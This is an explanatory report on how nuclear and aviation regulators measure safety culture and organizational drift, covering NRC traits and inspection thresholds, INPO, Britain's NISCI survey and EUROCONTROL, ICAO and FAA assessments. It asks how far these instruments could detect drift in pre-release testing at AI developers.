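# Measuring safety culture at AI developers with instruments from nuclear power and aviation

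## What are safety culture and drift?

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that decide how much weight an organization gives to safety. The idea comes from nuclear power and has spread to aviation, oil and gas, mining and medicine. People in those industries use it to explain why plants with sound equipment and thorough written procedures still have accidents. Regulators and companies try to measure it with questionnaires, interviews, inspection records and incident reports. They hope to notice, before anyone gets hurt, that an organization has begun to put output ahead of safety.

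AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar choice whenever more testing would delay a release. Whether instruments built for nuclear power and aviation could show such a company drifting towards unsafe practice depends on what they measure and on how the drift looks to people inside the company.

### From Three Mile Island to a definition

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems". They also faulted the NRC, which had "virtually ignored" operator training and the management of the utilities. J. N. Sorensen quotes these findings in the NRC's *Safety Culture*, a 2002 survey of the field, and notes that the idea behind them is much older.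 In the 1930s, Heinrich's "domino theory" treated a bad social environment as the first of five dominoes in an accident.

The term "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident and called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating plant, but did not define it. Two years later the group wrote of the "personal dedication and accountability" of everyone whose work affects plant safety. Sorensen thought this was still vague enough for a reader to dismiss safety culture as "another one of those things that seem like a good idea".

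IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) gave the term a proper definition: an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants. The word "overriding" is important because the report called for operators' policies to put plant safety above production and project schedules whenever they conflict. An organization that has never faced such a conflict has therefore given little evidence of whether safety is its overriding priority.

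The group conceded that attitudes are intangible and proposed judging them by their tangible signs. It also expected that organizations would respond to a description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added long lists of specific questions for self-examination. The NRC later drew up its own list of nine traits.

Safety culture has no generally accepted definition, as ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety regulator, acknowledges. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, attributes some of the difficulty to combining two ill-matched words. Anthropologists study cultures without grading them, but nobody can be neutral about safety. Some writers, including the IAEA's group, therefore treat safety culture as something an organization either has or lacks. For detecting a decline, it is more useful to assume that every organization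 has a safety culture, good or bad, and to ask whether it is improving or getting worse.

### Culture and climate

Most research on safety culture takes its model of culture from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) sorts culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them. The most visible are artefacts, such as meetings, posters, inspection reports, and the use or neglect of protective equipment. Next are espoused values, the beliefs that members profess in conversation, policies and training manuals. The least visible are basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they no longer notice them. A group acquires these assumptions by solving problems, and new recruits learn to treat what worked well enough as the correct way to think.

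Schein regards the assumptions as the essence of culture, and they need not be about safety. Guldenmund imagines an organization whose members consider written rules futile. They will also have a low opinion of safety rules, and a safety questionnaire will detect that. A manager who responds by rewriting the safety rules has misread the result, because the staff consider all written rules futile.

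Safety climate is what staff say about the priority of safety at one moment. Researchers were measuring it before the term "safety culture" was in use. Dov Zohar's 1980 questionnaire, included in Guldenmund's comparison of such surveys, covered topics such as managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of the required pace of work and the standing of the safety officer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, likens climate to a person's mood and culture to personality. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey of hospital staff, recommends "climate" for anything measured by questionnaire.

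Schein's levels explain why the recommendation is sound. A questionnaire asks people for their opinions, and a stated opinion is an espoused value. Guldenmund argues that asking people directly about their basic assumptions is no use, because they cannot see them. These assumptions show up mostly by contrast with a group that does things differently. The National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) identifies another limit, which is that researchers who write a questionnaire must decide in advance what a culture is like. If they leave out the assumption that matters most, the answers will not reveal it.

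Climate scores are still useful because they are cheap, numerical and easy to collect again the next year. But a steady score does not prove that an organization's underlying assumptions are unchanged, and a falling score does not show why it fell. According to Schein (1990), in *Organisational culture*, the need to explain such changes led researchers to the deeper concept of culture. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes his advice to study culture by looking for places where what an organization does conflicts with what it professes. This requires interviews, documents and observation.

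### Drift

Drift is a gradual move towards riskier practice, in which each step looks normal to those who take it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential account of the forces behind it. He pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: the point at which the firm fails economically, the most work staff will accept, and the limit of safe operation.

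No instruction settles every detail of a job, so people inside this space have a good deal of freedom, and they experiment. Rasmussen compared their small variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers press for cheaper ways of working and staff look for easier ones, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safe operation.

This can happen unnoticed because hazardous plants have several layers of defence. When one lapses, the others usually hold, so the lapse has no visible effect. How close one team is to the limit therefore depends on which defences other teams have let lapse. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the crew's routines had each economized in their own work, and none could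 see the combined effect. He interpreted the court reports on Chernobyl and on the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough the same way.

These cases are more useful as illustrations of the model than as tests of it, because Rasmussen started from disasters and worked backwards. He did not include firms that cut costs in much the same way and had no accident, so it is hard to tell how often this kind of migration leads to one.

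In Rasmussen's model, safety culture campaigns supply a "counter gradient", a push back from the limit that works only for as long as someone keeps pushing. He put more faith in making the limit visible to the people who work near it. He argued for measurement on the grounds that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

Rasmussen's model explains why work drifts, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why capable people fail to notice. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 when rubber seals in a booster rocket, called O-rings, failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. A presidential commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had overridden warnings and broken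 rules. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, likened NASA's earlier flights with damaged seals to Russian roulette.

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began with the same suspicion, but NASA's own records, more than 122,000 pages, changed her mind. Actions that the commission took for violations had followed NASA's procedures. For example, when a manager "waived" a launch constraint, he signed a document certifying that the problem had received an extra engineering review.

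Vaughan found the same sequence of decisions repeating launch after launch. A shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, and engineers treated the damage as a sign of possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the seals could tolerate it, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The first time, they set a numerical standard. After the next safe flight, that standard became a precedent, and in time the engineers accepted more damage than they had at the start. Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance and described the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier analyses.

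The warning signs were hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because a repair was followed by flights without damage. Others looked like flukes, and once damage became frequent, it came to seem routine. NASA's review system made this worse, because by the time a risk assessment reached the top, thick packages of charts and a day of argument had been cut to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan's *System Effects* found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank for years and the shuttle had returned safely, and the programme manager told reporters days after the accident that "we were comfortable with it."

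Whether Vaughan or the commission was right matters a lot for questionnaire design. Managers who knowingly take a risk might lie on a survey, but they know the true answer. People who have normalized a risk will sincerely report that they follow the rules and put safety first. If Vaughan is right, a 1985 survey of NASA's shuttle engineers could well have appeared to show a healthy safety culture.

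### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer gives its staff 30 working days to test each new model for dangerous behaviour before release. Before the second release, a rival announces a launch date and the test team is tired, so the managers cut the period to 27 days. Nothing bad happens. The next plan starts from 27 days because that is what the team did last time, and someone cuts it by a tenth again. After six such cuts, the period is 16 days. No single decision removed more than three days, and staff who joined halfway through have never seen a 30-day test. Staff now treat 16 days as normal, and a proposal for 20 would seem cautious to them.

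This story shows both of Rasmussen's pressures and Vaughan's precedent. The six releases without incident reassured everyone, though they were very weak evidence. If each release had a 1% chance of a serious failure after the full test and a 3% chance after the shortened tests, six in a row would pass without incident about 94% of the time with full testing and about 83% of the time with shortened testing, so the company should expect a clean record in either case.

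The shorter test period may also be harmless, since better software might let the team do in 16 days what used to take 30. To find out, one would also need to know what the tests cover and what they miss. A log of test periods would at least show the change, so that people could investigate it. A survey item such as "we have enough time to test" might not reveal it if staff judge "enough" by the previous release.

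### What the numbers mean

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator, such as a count of serious failures, changes afterward. An unplanned reactor shutdown can be both, because it follows careless maintenance but may precede a meltdown. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) explain that nuclear regulators rely on such lesser events because accidents are too rare to count, and suggest that safety culture surveys might give even earlier warning.

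It also matters which harm an indicator is meant to predict. Major-accident safety means preventing rare, severe failures of the technology, such as a reactor meltdown or an airliner crash. Personal safety means preventing injuries to workers, such as falls, burns and crushed fingers. A firm can be strict about helmets and handrails while its emergency valves decay. Yet according to Morrow and colleagues, earlier studies had measured only personal safety, by injury rates or by behaviour such as wearing protective equipment. Evidence about injuries is of little direct use to an AI developer, whose staff work mostly at desks.

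Researchers usually report the link between a survey score and an outcome as a correlation coefficient, written *r*. For a group of plants, they might compare each plant's score with its number of unplanned shutdowns. They express both as distances from the group's average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely numbers spread), multiply the two distances for each plant, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. At +1 the two measures rise together in a straight line, at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. If *r* is −0.3, a plant whose score is one standard deviation below average would be expected to have shutdowns about 0.3 standard deviations above average, though individual plants vary widely around that figure.

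Squaring *r* gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. Morrow and colleagues cite pooled analyses of earlier studies in which the correlation of safety culture scores with accident and injury rates ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. The shared variance is therefore about 5% to 15%. Even with the stronger correlation, about 85% of the variation in accident and injury rates has no straight-line relationship with the survey score. Shared variance also doesn't show which measure, if either, influences the other.

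Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A questionnaire is reliable if people answer it the same way twice when nothing has changed, or if their answers to several questions on one topic rise and fall together. Researchers usually report the second kind, called internal consistency, as a coefficient called alpha. A reliable instrument can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms heavy. An unreliable one makes real relationships harder to detect. If the true correlation is 0.5, and the survey and the outcome have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the expected correlation in the data is only about 0.32. Counts of rare events tend to be unreliable because much of the difference between a plant with no incidents this year and a plant with one is luck.

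Predictive validity is the degree to which a score taken now is related to outcomes measured later. To test it, Morrow and colleagues collected 2,876 survey responses from 63 American nuclear sites and compared each site's average with its performance in the same year and the following year. The later comparison is more informative because, within a single year, poor performance could affect the survey answers. For example, a run of shutdowns could lead staff to answer more negatively. The extra year does not fully remove that problem, since a troubled plant often stays troubled. Comparing sites also does not directly test whether a survey can detect drift, which happens within one organization over time. A questionnaire could rank 63 plants correctly and still not show that one of them is getting worse.

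## What do the nuclear industry's instruments measure?

Questionnaires are one of several sources of evidence about safety culture at a US nuclear plant. NRC inspectors record faults and label their causes, workers can take complaints straight to the regulator, and managers review the plant's own records every few months. All these people need an agreed description of a good safety culture, and the NRC published one in 2011.

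### The NRC's policy statement

The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff jointly commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals" in order to protect people and the environment. The policy covers everyone who holds or applies for an NRC licence, as well as suppliers of safety-related parts.

The commissioners also listed nine traits. A trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that puts safety first, particularly when it conflicts with production, schedule or cost. The wording is very general. One trait is that "communications maintain a focus on safety", and most managers would say that theirs do.

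NRC staff, industry representatives and members of the public held four workshops between December 2011 and January 2013 to make the list more specific. They added a tenth trait and divided the ten into 40 attributes, which appear in the NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* and in INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012). INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is an industry body that sends experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each station. The behaviours below come from the 40 attributes.

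| Trait in the NRC's policy | A behaviour that would show it |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Managers often visit working areas and promptly correct departures from standards |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff log even small faults, and someone regularly searches the whole log for trends |
| Personal accountability | Teams coordinate across departments so that no safety task falls between them |
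| Work processes | Workers follow the written procedure for the job |
| Continuous learning | The plant collects lessons from faults elsewhere and acts on them |
| Environment for raising concerns | A worker can raise a concern in confidence with someone outside the chain of management |
| Effective safety communication | Leaders promptly explain the reasons for an operating decision |
| Respectful work environment | Managers invite disagreement and tell staff what they did about a concern |
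| Questioning attitude | A worker who meets an unexpected condition stops until someone has assessed the risk |

An outsider could check some of these behaviours from records, such as whether anyone analyses the fault log. Others require watching people at work or asking them. Even good records of a behaviour can mislead. Under "work processes", for example, INPO also wants plants to change design margins only through "a systematic and rigorous process". NASA's engineers formally reviewed each increase in the O-ring damage they accepted, so an assessor looking for such a process would have found one.

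The NRC expects plants to foster these traits but does not require them to, which critics regard as a weakness. In its brochure *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the NRC states that the policy "is not a regulation", that the traits "were not developed for inspection purposes", and that it "does not monitor or trend" them. It therefore has no scores over time to show whether, for example, questioning attitudes among a plant's staff have improved since 2011. It does track whether plants comply with its rules, and it says this information may point to problems in their safety culture.

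### What INPO adds

INPO had published its own list in 2004, two years after the discovery of severe corrosion in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), an advisory group made up mainly of utility executives defined safety culture as the values and behaviours, "modeled by its leaders and internalized by its members", that make nuclear safety an organization's overriding priority. They set out eight principles:

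1. Each person, whatever their job, answers for nuclear safety.
2. Leaders show by what they do that safety matters to them.
3. People at all levels trust one another.
4. Decisions put safety ahead of other goals.
5. Staff treat nuclear technology as a special case with its own hazards.
6. Managers encourage staff to question what they see.
7. The organization learns from experience.
8. It keeps checking how safe it is, partly through outsiders.

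Plants then had to work with both INPO's and the NRC's vocabularies, and INPO acknowledged that this had caused confusion about what mattered. In its 2012 document, INPO adopted the NRC's definition, which describes safety as something to emphasize rather than as the overriding priority. INPO explained that the new wording had to suit every industry that uses nuclear technology, but insisted that at power plants nuclear safety "remains the overriding priority".

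Some topics also changed rank. Freedom to raise concerns was one bullet point under "trust" in 2004 and became a separate trait in 2012. The special nature of nuclear technology dropped from a principle to an attribute of the questioning attitude.

The tenth trait, which the NRC's policy lacks, is decision-making. The workshop panel thought it as important as the other nine. One of its attributes is a conservative bias: staff must show that a proposed action is safe before they proceed, and nobody has to show that it is unsafe in order to stop it. This attribute is easier to check than most, because an assessor can take a recent disputed decision and ask which side had to prove its case.

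INPO also treats safety culture as a continuum along which a plant is always moving. It advises leaders to measure safety culture often and look at trends rather than absolute values. The advice is sensible for anyone worried about drift, but it requires an instrument that stays the same from year to year.

### From a faulty pump to a cross-cutting issue

The NRC uses a separate process to look for cultural weaknesses during inspections. It added this process to its reactor oversight in 2006 because of Davis-Besse, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

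The process starts with a finding, which is a more-than-minor fault that the plant's staff should have prevented. Inspectors grade each finding by its effect on risk, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. Until May 2026, an inspector could then attach a cross-cutting aspect, a label for the organizational weakness behind the fault. The 23 aspects covered three areas: human performance (14), problem identification and resolution (6), and the freedom of staff to raise concerns, called the "safety-conscious work environment" (3).

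In a hypothetical case, a technician services a backup cooling pump from memory and leaves out a step, and the pump fails its next test. A second pump was working, so the inspector grades the finding green. The technician ignored the written procedure, which suggests the aspect "procedure adherence". But the planners had allowed two hours for a four-hour job, which suggests "work management", because the department was short-staffed, which suggests "resources". The inspector has to pick the aspect that fits best.

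Under the rule in force in 2014, a plant had a cross-cutting theme if four findings within twelve months shared the same aspect. If three more technicians skipped procedures that year, the plant had a theme, but the same four cases would not have counted as one if the inspectors had attributed two of them to work management.

NRC staff conceded in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that the choice of label is sometimes subjective, because many events have several causes. They added that inspectors and plants spend more effort on this choice as a plant nears a threshold. The count is therefore most open to argument near a threshold, where it matters most.

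### How the thresholds changed

In 2015, the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings with the same aspect to six. Alternatively, a plant could have a theme for a whole area, with 20 findings in human performance or 12 in problem identification and resolution. The NRC also required a theme to persist through three consecutive assessments before it became a cross-cutting issue, the formal statement that the regulator is concerned.

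Few plants have reached these thresholds. From 2015 to 2025 the NRC counted 12 area-level themes and six aspect-level themes, and it opened only two cross-cutting issues. When its staff applied the old threshold of four to the same years, they found 89 themes, half of which lasted for a single assessment. The staff concluded that plants were correcting their weaknesses without the NRC having to step in.

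That may be right, but chance would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a healthy plant averages two findings a year with a given label, and they arrive at random. By chance alone, it would have at least four findings in about 14% of years and at least six in fewer than 2%. Clusters of this kind usually disappear without anyone fixing anything. But the higher threshold would also miss more real declines. If the plant got worse and its average doubled to four, it would reach the old threshold of four in about 57% of years and the new threshold of six in only about 21%.

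The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 pushed the NRC to make its oversight cheaper. Its staff considered three options for cross-cutting issues: leave the system alone, abolish it, or drop the 23 aspects and label each finding only with one of the three areas. Some in the industry wanted to abolish the system, arguing that plants already monitor their own culture. The staff objected that this would remove the only part of reactor oversight that tracks safety culture, and that plants with themes had been more likely to decline the following year. They recommended labelling by area. The commissioners agreed in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 26 January, and the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) added the change to the inspection manual on 14 May.

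The staff argued mainly that the change would make labelling faster and more consistent, and it probably will. They also argued that area-level themes had occurred twice as often as aspect-level ones, which suggested to them that areas are the stronger indicator. This second argument is weak, because how often a theme occurs depends on where someone set the threshold for it, and a more frequent theme is not necessarily a more accurate indicator.

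The pump finding would now count toward the 20 human-performance findings that make a theme. Four findings about technicians skipping procedures would add four to that total, as would four unrelated lapses in training, supervision and planning. The plant can still find the pattern of skipped procedures in its own records, but the NRC's count no longer shows it.

The NRC is also inspecting less. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that the NRC voted on 25 March 2026 for a smaller programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, it cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. NRC staff had justified the cut in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) by citing the industry's improved record, including a fall of about 60% since 2000 in the yearly number of events that could have led to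 reactor core damage. They also proposed changing the test for which faults are serious enough to document, and the NRC revised its rules accordingly in May.

Both changes affect the number of findings, even if the culture at the plants stays the same. If findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, a site that would have had 32 human-performance findings under the old programme would now have about 20, and would only just reach the threshold. In January the commissioners told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds or propose another objective test, but the May manual still sets the thresholds at 20 and 12. Anyone who compares a plant's findings before and after 2026 will have to allow for both changes to avoid mistaking the effect of less thorough inspection for an improvement.

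### What the regulator does about a theme

A theme leads to several rounds of letters. Twice a year, the NRC's regional office looks back over the previous twelve months. The NRC manual sets out what happens next:

1. At the first assessment with a theme, the office records it in a letter to the plant and reviews what the plant is doing about the causes.
2. At the second in a row, it records the theme again and considers a follow-up inspection.
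3. At the third, it opens a cross-cutting issue and states what the plant must do to close it.
4. If the issue is still open at the next assessment, the office may ask the plant to respond in writing or at a public meeting, and may request an independent assessment of its safety culture.
5. If that fails too, senior NRC officials may meet the company's board of directors.

Three twelve-month periods that overlap by six months cover two years, so the regulator is unlikely to declare an issue until about two years after the first finding. The office may close an issue while the count is still above the threshold if it is confident in the plant's efforts.

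A plant's category of oversight depends on how serious its individual findings are, so themes and issues alone do not move it into a stricter one. The NRC's stated purpose is to prompt a plant to act "before more significant performance issues emerge".

### Allegations

Workers who don't trust their managers can take an allegation directly to the NRC. An allegation is an unproven claim that something at a regulated site is unsafe or improper. After retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC said in a 1996 policy that it expects workers to be able to raise such concerns without fear.

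Allegations feed into the same assessments as inspection findings. Before each annual review, the NRC's enforcement office tells the regional office what it has learned from them. The NRC uses a much lower threshold for this area than for the other two, because one of the following within 18 months is enough for a theme:

- An inspection finding shows that more than one person has become reluctant to raise concerns. The number and nature of recent allegations help inspectors to judge this.
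- The plant has received a "chilling effect letter", in which the NRC tells it that workers may be afraid to speak up.
- The NRC has taken serious enforcement action over discrimination, or issued an order that involved it.

The NRC also gives plants longer to recover, on the grounds that such problems take time to appear and to fix. It opens a cross-cutting issue only at the fourth consecutive assessment.

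A count of allegations is hard to interpret by itself. It may rise because the plant has become less safe, because workers have stopped trusting the internal channels, or because a campaign has told them how to complain. It may fall because conditions have improved or because workers are afraid to complain. The details are more useful than the total. If six complaints come from one maintenance crew and all describe the same supervisor, an inspector knows which crew and supervisor to look into.

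### The plant's own monitoring panel

The industry had its own objection to cross-cutting issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, argued in the draft guideline NEI 09-07, *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009), that the NRC was drawing general conclusions about culture from too little data. It proposed that plants monitor themselves using all the information they had, while NRC inspectors observed, and that the NRC stop declaring cross-cutting issues. The NRC kept its system, and the industry started its own as a voluntary initiative.

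The proposal centres on a panel of experienced managers at each plant. They review NRC findings, reports from INPO's visits, internal audits, the log of faults and repairs, and trends in the use of the confidential employee concerns programme. They also look at everyday signs of strain, such as postponed maintenance, unfilled jobs, and the workarounds operators use when equipment doesn't work properly. The panel reports every quarter to the plant's senior leaders, who meet twice a year to discuss the plant's culture.

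Several of these measures could reveal drift that a survey would miss. Staff may now regard a long maintenance backlog as normal, but the records will still show that it used to be half as long. The review panel is a weakness, however, because the guideline recommends choosing its members from the managers responsible for the various sources. Some of them will therefore be judging evidence about their own departments, and they may have normalized the same risks as everyone else. The Institute partly recognized this, since it also wanted plants to consult outside advisers, who can notice cultural problems that staff have stopped seeing.

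Every two years the plant would also carry out a fuller assessment. All staff receive a survey, and then a team visits the site to interview people and watch them work. A self-assessment team normally has eight members, half of them from the plant, and spends a week on site. A third-party team comes entirely from outside the company, includes a behavioural scientist, and stays about two weeks.

The team studies the survey results before it arrives and uses them to decide what the interviews should examine closely. It scores each interview against INPO's principles during the visit, so that it can schedule more interviews where a problem seems to be emerging. This is efficient, but it gives the survey a lot of influence over the interviews. If staff sincerely give a reassuring answer about something that has gradually gotten worse, the interviewers have less reason to ask about it.

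### An IAEA self-assessment

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends having staff describe how their organization works before anyone grades it. It warns that an assessment designed to find faults and list corrections usually makes people defensive and captures only the shallow part of a culture. It also advises plants to get outside help for their first self-assessment, because the job requires skills in psychology and sociology that engineers often lack.

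The team uses five methods: document review, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups. It draws themes and conclusions from each method separately before combining them. The team describes the culture as it is and compares it with the IAEA's framework of five characteristics of a strong safety culture.

Keeping each method's results separate at first makes contradictions easier to see. At a hypothetical plant, 90% of staff agree in the questionnaire that they would stop a job if they felt unsure, but the work records show that nobody has stopped one in two years. At a morning briefing, the supervisor asks for questions and moves on after a second. A new employee says in an interview that colleagues advised against holding up work. The team can investigate this contradiction, which an average of the four results would have hidden. It doesn't prove that the plant is unsafe,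 since two years without a stoppage might mean that the work was well planned.

The results of such an in-depth assessment depend heavily on the team's skill, and much of the output is description. Two teams could visit the same plant three years apart and write different reports because they noticed different things, which makes it hard to tell a change in the plant from a change in the observers.

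### Britain's survey

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, ONR, has gone further in standardizing its questionnaire. Researchers at Alliance Manchester Business School developed the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI) on its behalf, and any organization in the British nuclear industry can use it free of charge. It covers six dimensions, which ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) explains:

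- **Senior leadership** and **line management** each cover communication, consistency and openness. They are separate because workers see the two groups differently.
- **Immersion** covers whether staff feel valued or have disengaged.
- **Accountability** covers whether the organization treats people fairly when something goes wrong.
- **Challenge** covers whether people question what they see.
- **Reporting** covers whether they are willing to report problems and believe that the organization will learn from them.

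Like any questionnaire, NISCI measures safety climate, although ONR defines safety culture in terms of "underlying assumptions". ONR says that organizations should use the survey only alongside other evidence, such as interviews. It also reports that the scores can predict safety performance as rated by staff and inspectors, a validity claim that needs separate examination.

The six dimensions divide into 15 sub-dimensions, and the survey comes in forms of 60, 30 and 15 questions. The shorter forms save little time, taking up to 15 minutes rather than up to 20, and probably lose a good deal of precision. If the questions are spread evenly, the full form has four for each sub-dimension and the shortest has one. By the standard formula for test length, if four similar questions together have a reliability of 0.8, one alone has a reliability of 0.5. The shortest form may be adequate for tracking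 an overall score, but it is a poor basis for saying that a particular sub-dimension has declined.

Organizations must use the full form the first time so that ONR can build benchmarks. Each then sees its results next to the industry's average and quartiles. Organizations may add up to five rated questions and five open ones, but they cannot change the standard wording, so results can be compared across companies and years. If every company drifts at the same pace, the benchmarks won't reveal it, because each company keeps its place in the ranking. A company that wants to detect drift should therefore also compare its scores with its own earlier ones.

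Survey responses are anonymous. Employers get summary reports but cannot download the underlying data, which might reveal who said what. ONR's administrators can see each organization's results, but under its policy they "will not share any attributable survey results with ONR inspectors".

This rule should make the answers more honest. Managers have less reason to coach their staff if a bad score cannot prompt an inspection, and staff need not worry that candid answers will get their plant into trouble. But the regulator gives up an early warning. A company's scores could fall three years in a row, and the inspectors responsible for its sites would not learn of it from NISCI unless the company chose to tell them.

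## What do aviation's surveys and reporting systems measure?

European air traffic control has a safety culture survey in which neither the employer nor the agency behind the survey sees the raw answers, much the same safeguard as in Britain's nuclear survey. Aviation also relies heavily on voluntary reports, in which a pilot or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard that perhaps nobody else noticed. For some kinds of event, aircraft recorders provide a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

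### The EUROCONTROL survey

European air traffic organizations started measuring safety culture in response to a runway collision at Milan's Linate airport in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. EUROCONTROL began with methods from nuclear power. To adapt them, researchers interviewed 52 air traffic staff and tried a draft questionnaire on 537 more in four countries, according to *Development of a methodology for understanding and enhancing safety culture*. Air traffic organizations in 33 European states have since used the survey.

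The form described in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* has 48 questions on eight topics, including managers' commitment to safety, the reporting of incidents, staffing and training. Kirwan, Reader and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Curve*, describe a slightly longer version and explain how a survey runs, which usually takes between six months and a year:

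1. The organizers adapt the questions to the organization and persuade its senior managers to support the survey.
2. For about a month, staff rate statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Their answers go directly to a third party, typically a university.
3. The university analyses the answers and scores the organization on each topic.
4. Groups of people who do similar work, such as controllers or engineers, discuss the results in workshops.
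5. The survey team presents a final report to managers and staff.

The workshops are necessary because the scores are often ambiguous. Many neutral answers may mean that staff are unsure, that the statement doesn't apply to their work, or that they would rather not say. At easyJet, fatigue came up as a problem in the survey, and the workshops linked it to how the airline drew up its rosters. Some air traffic organizations consider the workshops the most valuable part of the process.

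A European research programme also tried the survey outside air traffic control. It received 7,239 valid responses from pilots. Pilots on insecure contracts generally gave lower scores than those with permanent jobs, but the respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. At Airbus, researchers surveyed only the design division, about 2,000 of 70,000 employees. The results were positive, but fewer people responded than the team had hoped, probably because staff already received so many surveys and messages. Participants warned that attention to safety varied a lot between departments.

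A company-wide average can hide a serious local decline. If the score of a 2,000-person division fell by one point on a five-point scale, the average for a company of 70,000 would fall by only about 0.03 points.

Comparisons between countries are also difficult. Reader, who helped develop the survey, reports that in research on 13,000 air traffic staff, safety culture partly reflected national attitudes to uncertainty and to challenging authority. Comparing an organization with its own past scores largely avoids this problem, but only if the organization keeps repeating the survey. Kirwan and colleagues mention that some organizations have postponed surveys during a reorganization because they feared negative answers. This leaves a gap in the record when working habits are especially likely to change.

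### ICAO's interviews

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has an interview guide for assessing national aviation authorities. It covers six subjects: commitment, fairness, information, awareness, adaptability and behaviour. Interviewers ask managers and staff matching questions and request examples each time. They ask managers how they demonstrate their commitment to safety, and ask staff how managers demonstrate it. If managers describe difficult decisions but staff remember only posters, comparing their answers reveals a difference that an average score would not show.

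The interviewer then rates each answer as low, medium or high maturity using written descriptions. One question is what usually triggers a safety improvement. An authority rates low if it acts only after a serious event or because of bad press, and high if it acts on staff reports and trends before anything goes wrong.

The scale has only three levels, so an authority could get considerably worse and still rate "medium". The ratings also depend on the interviewer's judgment, so ICAO recommends that the same specialists carry out any reassessment. It tells them to give feedback and observations rather than formal findings, which probably makes people more candid. Like the organizations that postponed their surveys, ICAO prefers not to carry out assessments during major change or industrial unrest, unless there is a particular concern, such as a rise in incidents.

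### The FAA assesses itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, assesses the safety culture of its own Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reviews the first two rounds of these assessments.

In 2022 the FAA used a commercial questionnaire on general organizational culture. Only 30% of staff responded, and their answers suggested that they saw the office as more "passive/defensive" than its senior managers wanted it to be. But a general style of behaviour is weak evidence about safety, and some respondents could not see how the questions related to their work. The FAA had added 13 questions of its own, ten about reporting concerns and only three about learning and flexibility.

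In 2023 the FAA replaced this questionnaire with one based on ten safety culture traits from the IAEA, which closely resemble the NRC's. It had more than 80 questions, but each person received a random selection of 20, two for each trait, and needed less than eight minutes on average. The response rate rose to 37%, compared with 70% or more in the NRC's surveys of its own staff. FAA officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up, but that leaders could explain decisions better, senior leaders could set a more visible example, and the office could share lessons better.

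The committee approved of the new questionnaire, although the FAA had developed it too quickly for extensive statistical testing. Because the questionnaire changed, the FAA cannot tell from the two surveys whether its culture improved between 2022 and 2023.

The low response rate makes even the 2023 results uncertain. If 80% of respondents say they can speak freely, the true figure for all staff could be from 30% to 93%, depending on how the 63% who didn't respond would have answered. The respondents' mix of managers and frontline staff resembled the whole office's, which is reassuring, but people of any rank who distrust management may be less likely to respond. Random selection of questions also reduces the number of answers to each one. On average, fewer than one in ten employees answered any particular question, so a team of 50 would supply about four or five answers.

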